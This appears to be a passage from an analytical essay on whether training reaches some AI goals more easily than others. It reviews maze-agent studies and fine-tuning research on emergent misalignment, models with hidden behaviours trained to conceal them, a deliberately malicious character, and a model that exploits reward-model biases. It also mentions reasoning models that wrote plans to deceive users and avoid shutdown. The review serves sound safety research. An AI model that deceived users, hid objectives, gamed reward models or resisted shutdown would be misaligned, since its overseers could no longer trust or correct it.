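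A gap under one procedure therefore refutes the claim that goals are equally easy to reach under *every* procedure, but they may still be equally easy to reach under another. If ten procedures all made the goals nearly equally easy to reach, that would be encouraging, but the procedures might share an important feature, such as adjusting weights by gradient descent. More runs wouldn't rule out the influence of such a shared feature, or show whether the result holds for very different mazes. Similarly, Knopov and Shvai warn that repeated runs on a single test set can't show how two methods compare on another benchmark.

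Finding that crosses and rings are equally easy goals also doesn't show that other kinds of goals are equally easy. Swapping labels can't turn making paperclips into looking after people. Even reversing a reward usually changes a task's difficulty. For example, it is much easier for a robot to fall over than to stay upright. To compare such goals, researchers need a measure of task difficulty, and they should check whether their conclusion holds under other measures.

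A competent agent may not have learned the intended goal. An agent that earns points for reaching crosses in these mazes might have learned to avoid rings and go to whatever else is there. When measuring how much training an agent needs to seek crosses, researchers could also require it to choose the cross over an object it has never seen. Under this harder standard, the two goals might no longer take the same amount of training.

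A result is even less certain to carry over to much larger agents. A larger network might learn to recognise any shape almost immediately, in which case the gap between crosses and rings would disappear. But a maze agent can't represent a goal such as fairness, so experiments on maze agents can't show whether that goal would need unusually much training in an agent that could represent it. Researchers could repeat the experiment with networks of several sizes, but even if the ratio between the training needed for the two shapes fell steadily as the networks grew, the trend might not continue in agents with very different abilities. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think it would be infeasible to run experiments like theirs on the most advanced AI models.

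The table lists the main possible outcomes for relabelled goals, with k set at 1.25. The last row also covers a wider sample of goals.

| Outcome | Possibility reading | Accessibility reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agents learn both goals, and the interval for the cost ratio lies inside 0.80 to 1.25 | Confirmed for both goals at this competence | Supported within a factor of 1.25 for this procedure and these goals; exact equality is refuted if the interval excludes 1 |
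| Agents learn both goals, and the interval lies completely outside 0.80 to 1.25 | Confirmed for both goals at this competence | Refuted within a factor of 1.25 for this procedure, and task difficulty can't explain the gap |
| Agents learn both goals, and the interval is partly inside and partly outside, such as 0.92 to 1.27 | Confirmed for both goals at this competence | Undecided within a factor of 1.25 |
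| Agents learn one goal, but every run on the other fails | Confirmed for both goals, because a programmer can swap the objects in a successful agent's input | Refuted for this procedure if there were enough runs and the budget was well over 1.25 times the cost of the successful goal; otherwise undecided |
| Every run on both goals fails | No evidence either way | No evidence about the cost ratio |
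| The costs are equal, but the learner's symmetry guaranteed this | Confirmed for both goals if agents learned them | No new evidence |
| There is a clear gap above 1.25 under some procedures, but the costs are equal within 1.25 under others | Confirmed for both goals at this competence | Refuted as a claim about every procedure, but supported for some |
| Many procedures and network sizes give costs within the stated factor, after allowing for task difficulty, for nearly all goals in a large random sample | Supported for nearly every goal in the sampled distribution, up to the competence tested | Strongly supported for that distribution and for similar procedures and sizes |

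## What does fine-tuning of language models show about which goals training reaches?

The maze agents learned their skills and goals together, from the same rewards, but a language model acquires most of its skill first, in pretraining. It learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which requires a great deal of knowledge but doesn't reward any particular goal. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it behaves like a helpful assistant or specialises in some task. Garfinkel doubted that capabilities and goals come from separate processes, but the processes are closer to separate for language models than for most systems.

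Experiments with fine-tuning therefore start from a competent model and test which dispositions, or tendencies to respond in a certain way, further training can easily give it. The starting weights are far from neutral. A pretrained model may need much less training to acquire some dispositions than others, like the lock-opening network whose weights already favoured one first action.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

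In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. Nothing in the examples labels the code as insecure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), when the researchers asked the resulting model about other things, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave misaligned answers to a selection of questions 20% of the time and to a larger set 5.9% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

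Owain Evans, who led the project, described several control experiments in a talk. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans 2025) reports that models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and that models trained on insecure code mostly did not either if the user had asked for it and given a reason. The effect therefore depends on more than the code itself. Supplying a hidden flaw to a novice suggests a malicious assistant in a way that supplying insecure code on request does not.

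Before publishing, the researchers gave others in the field a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. By the researchers' own account, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), people found the real results highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, Evans cites this survey to someone who thought the result was straightforward. The survey is a useful check on hindsight, but it shows only that people could not predict what training would do and has no bearing on which agents are possible.

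Evans offers a tentative explanation. An aligned assistant would rarely write insecure code without warning the user, so each training step can improve the model's predictions by making the assistant slightly more malicious. Malice limited to code would be enough to explain the examples, but because every example shows bad behaviour, nothing in the data pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere.

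### Teaching only the bad medical advice

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why training doesn't settle on the narrow behaviour. They created new datasets of harmful advice that produced misalignment more consistently than insecure code. After they fine-tuned one model on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad advice on medical questions around 60% of the time and misaligned answers to general questions around 40% of the time.

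They first tried to keep the behaviour narrow by mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Broad misalignment disappeared when they diluted the bad advice about twelvefold, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What worked was a penalty on changes outside medicine. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises a loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each word in the training answers. The researchers minimised this instead:

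loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's. It is zero if they are identical, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes any change. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a smaller λ, a model could pass the same test despite having learned a weak form of the broad disposition. That disposition reappeared when the researchers scaled up the change to the model's weights.

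They then compared the narrow and broad solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency.** They scaled the change that fine-tuning had made up or down and measured the loss on the medical data at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, and usually did so with a smaller change.
- **Stability.** They replaced the learned change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. With ε at 0.6, for example, this is 0.8x + 0.6y. At any given noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models reverted to broad misalignment.
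- **Influence on pretraining data.** For a change of a given size, the broad solution altered the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow one did.

It is odd that a broadly malicious model should be better at predicting bad medical advice than a narrow one. This may be because the narrow model must first recognise medical questions, and even rare failures to do so can raise its loss sharply. For example, suppose the broad model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. The narrow model gives it 0.7 in nine cases out of ten, but only 0.01 in the tenth, when it fails to recognise the question as medical. The narrow model then has a higher average probability (0.63) but also a higher loss (0.78). However, language models are very good at telling whether a question is medical, and nobody has shown that they make this mistake often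 enough to explain the difference.

The narrow model modestly confirms the possibility reading, because it shows that a system can combine harmful medical advice with normal behaviour elsewhere. It also shows that training can reach this combination. The results give less support to the accessibility reading, because ordinary fine-tuning produced the broad disposition, while the narrow one needed a special penalty and disappeared without it.

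However, this comparison differs from the one between crosses and rings. Both dispositions fit the same training data, so the experiment shows which one training is more likely to produce, as the moved coin did in CoinRun. It doesn't show how much training two separately rewarded goals require. The narrow disposition may also be harder to learn because it contains a condition that the broad one lacks. A fairer test would compare models that give bad advice only about medicine with models that give it only about law, with the same penalty for both.

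The measures describe after the fact what training favours. In a 2025 talk of the same title, Soligo acknowledged that they lack a strong theoretical basis and that the team had not tested whether they can predict how a new model will generalise.

### How broad is the effect?

On the larger set of questions, the insecure-code model misbehaved only about one time in twenty. One critic pointed out that a jailbroken GPT-4o, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, misbehaved almost as often, at 5.2%. The newer datasets produce much higher rates, but they consist of advice, and many of the test questions ask for advice. A model trained on bad medical advice that gives bad relationship advice has generalized less far than a model trained on bad code that advocates murder.

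Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the effect of format by rewriting the same content in different formats, for example turning medical advice into code and code into advice. Changing the format alone cut misalignment by 52.5% on average, and advice produced more misalignment than code.

They also used the original model's internal representations to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the training data. The farther a question was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful training. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of each network that gave the best results, so the relationship for a single question is probably weaker. Still, this is good evidence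 that the misalignment fades with distance from the training data and isn't a complete change of character.

Researchers also disagree about whether different datasets produce the same kind of misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same internal direction for misalignment, and that removing it makes them behave better. Li and colleagues found similar directions for medical and financial advice (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 is identical), but not for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised them to 15.28%. So training may easily reach several kinds of misalignment, with the data determining which one a model acquires.

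*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution, because it shows that a comparison of how easily training reaches good and bad dispositions can partly measure the length of the training answers. The researchers alternately trained a model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, as few as 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky training then had little effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment itself.

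In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on the same data with different learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time, could avoid the broad solution. They found no run that both fitted the risky financial advice equally well and left the model meaningfully better aligned. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, but the experiment covered only one model and one dataset.

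Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written online. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser extent. The second result is hard to explain if a model becomes misaligned only because its training data implies malice. Some of the effect may come from fine-tuning weakening the model's earlier safety training.

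### What pretraining makes easy

If certain dispositions are easy to reach, pretraining is the most likely reason. Evans reports that base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to be assistants, also become emergently misaligned. When he and his colleagues tested both kinds of model in the same way, the base models were more misaligned. So the effect can't depend entirely on assistant training. For instance, it can't just be fine-tuning reversing an "aligned" character that assistant training gave the model.

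Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained and misaligned models question by question. The correlation between their harmlessness scores averaged about 0.3, so one model's scores account for roughly 9% of the variation in the other's. The internal activity that each question produced before the harmful fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in later scores. The starting model therefore affects the result, but so does the fine-tuning data.

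This evidence is indirect. To show that pretraining makes a disposition easy to train, researchers would have to pretrain models on different text, then see how much fine-tuning each needed to acquire it. Soligo acknowledges in her talk that her team ran no such experiments. Zhang and colleagues do cite a 2026 study in which Tice and others found that expectations about AI alignment formed in pretraining still influence a model after later training. The maze agents' lasting preference for their first goals was a much simpler case of earlier training shaping later behavior.

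Heylighen argued that human writing gives language models human values, which stop them from proposing monstrous plans. Emergent misalignment suggests that he was partly right. Training on human writing seems to make human-like dispositions easy to reach, but that writing contains villains as well as decent people, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples led a model to recommend muffins made with antifreeze. Training may reach a stereotypically evil character far more easily than an indifferent paperclip maximiser, because there are few examples of the latter to imitate.

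### Training in a chosen disposition

Researchers have also deliberately given models unusual dispositions. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models with hidden behaviours for others to practise detecting. The 14 behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B either on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess. All 56 showed their behaviour more often than the original model did.

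Researchers used one recipe and the same amount of data to train the same network either to flatter or to oppose regulation, which gives some support to the one-procedure claim. The project doesn't show that the behaviours were equally easy to instil. People chose the behaviours, and flattery can appear in almost any conversation while a secret loyalty appears in few, so the researchers' scores for different behaviours aren't directly comparable.

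The best figures on how fine-tuning affects ability come from character training, which gives an assistant a particular personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) described each of 11 characters, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving, in roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model gave answers in character, and the researchers trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. They then trained the smaller model on its own written reflections and on conversations it had with itself in character.

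Maiya and colleagues tested three of the characters on standard benchmarks. The "flourishing" character puts the good of humanity first, and the "misaligned" character hides malice in apparently helpful advice. MMLU consists of exam questions on many subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. Scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
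|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned character caused notable losses. That is fair for MMLU, where the margins of error are over 3 points. But on TruthfulQA, where the margin of error is 1.2 points, Qwen also lost about 7 points with each of the two benevolent characters.

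The misaligned character may have scored low because it was instructed to give plausible answers that mislead people, rather than because malice makes a model less capable. Qwen's MMLU score barely changed, which suggests that a malicious character can keep its knowledge. To find out which explanation accounts for Llama's 13-point drop, researchers could use a task where a malicious assistant needs the right answer to do harm.

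These results support the possibility reading for dispositions, because a model of roughly the same ability can be loving or malicious. However, all three models have fewer than 10 billion weights and are far from superhuman. The results don't settle the accessibility reading, because Maiya and colleagues revised the characters' instructions after testing early models and did not compare how much training each character needed.

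### Do preferences converge as models grow?

If more capable models came to have the same values, that would be evidence for a link between intelligence and goals. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a consistent utility function could produce the choices models make between many pairs of outcomes. It reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences. The work is also associated with a claim that larger models' preferences grow more alike.

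Greater coherence is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because a paperclip maximiser's preferences would be perfectly coherent. Greater coherence may not even show that the models have goals. A model that chooses at random between each pair of three outcomes will contradict itself a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. A better model might simply answer questionnaires more consistently. Critics of such questionnaires also doubt that the answers predict behaviour. Maiya and colleagues cite studies that found only a weak correlation between how assistants describe their personalities and how people perceive them.

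If models' preferences grew more similar as the models became more competent, that would count against the independence claim, since we could then infer something about a model's preferences from its competence. But companies train their models on much the same text and want much the same kind of assistant, so the similarity needn't come from intelligence.

Character training shows how strong such a shared influence can be. Maiya and colleagues told their models to adopt one of two personality traits without revealing their choice, and had another model judge from the answers which trait they had chosen. Training all three models on the loving character raised the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits from 0.44 to 0.87, without making them more capable.

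### Is a fine-tuned disposition a final goal?

Most of these dispositions are weak candidates for final goals. A model that gives a malicious answer one time in five and a kind one otherwise isn't reliably pursuing anything. Soligo's talk describes emergent misalignment as obvious, non-agentic and non-deceptive. There are hints of more goal-directed behavior in the reasoning models Evans describes, which write out their thoughts before answering. After fine-tuning on harmful data, some of them wrote plans to deceive the user, including one to avoid being shut down. But they did so only sometimes, and Evans calls the work early.

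Character training changes a model's manner more than its aims. When someone asks where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of Llama all decline, each in its own style. The characters persist when a user tells the model to stop role-playing, so they go deeper than an instruction to act a part. The AuditBench models, in contrast, were trained to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and were tested with an instruction saying that they are PRISM-4. Behaviours that belong to that role could disappear when the model stops playing it.

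The strongest candidate is a model with a hidden objective, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score an assistant's answers during training. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and to answers that end with film recommendations. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting all but five of these biases. Afterwards, the model also exploited the five that had been left out.

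The model had only read about the last five biases and had never practised exploiting them, so a collection of separate habits wouldn't explain this result. It behaved as if it had learned to do whatever reward models favour. But it generalised to the five biases in this way only when the researchers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, not when they trained it simply to imitate the better ones. The same objective was therefore easier to instil with one algorithm than with another, as with the rewards for the lock.

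Even this does not show that the model has a final goal. It might exploit the biases because it has learned that assistants like it behave this way, or to gain approval. Researchers could test this by giving it tasks where getting a high score from a reward model takes several steps of planning, conflicts with pleasing the user, and earns no approval from anyone. If the model still worked out how to get the high score, that would be much stronger evidence that training had given a generally capable system a strange final goal.
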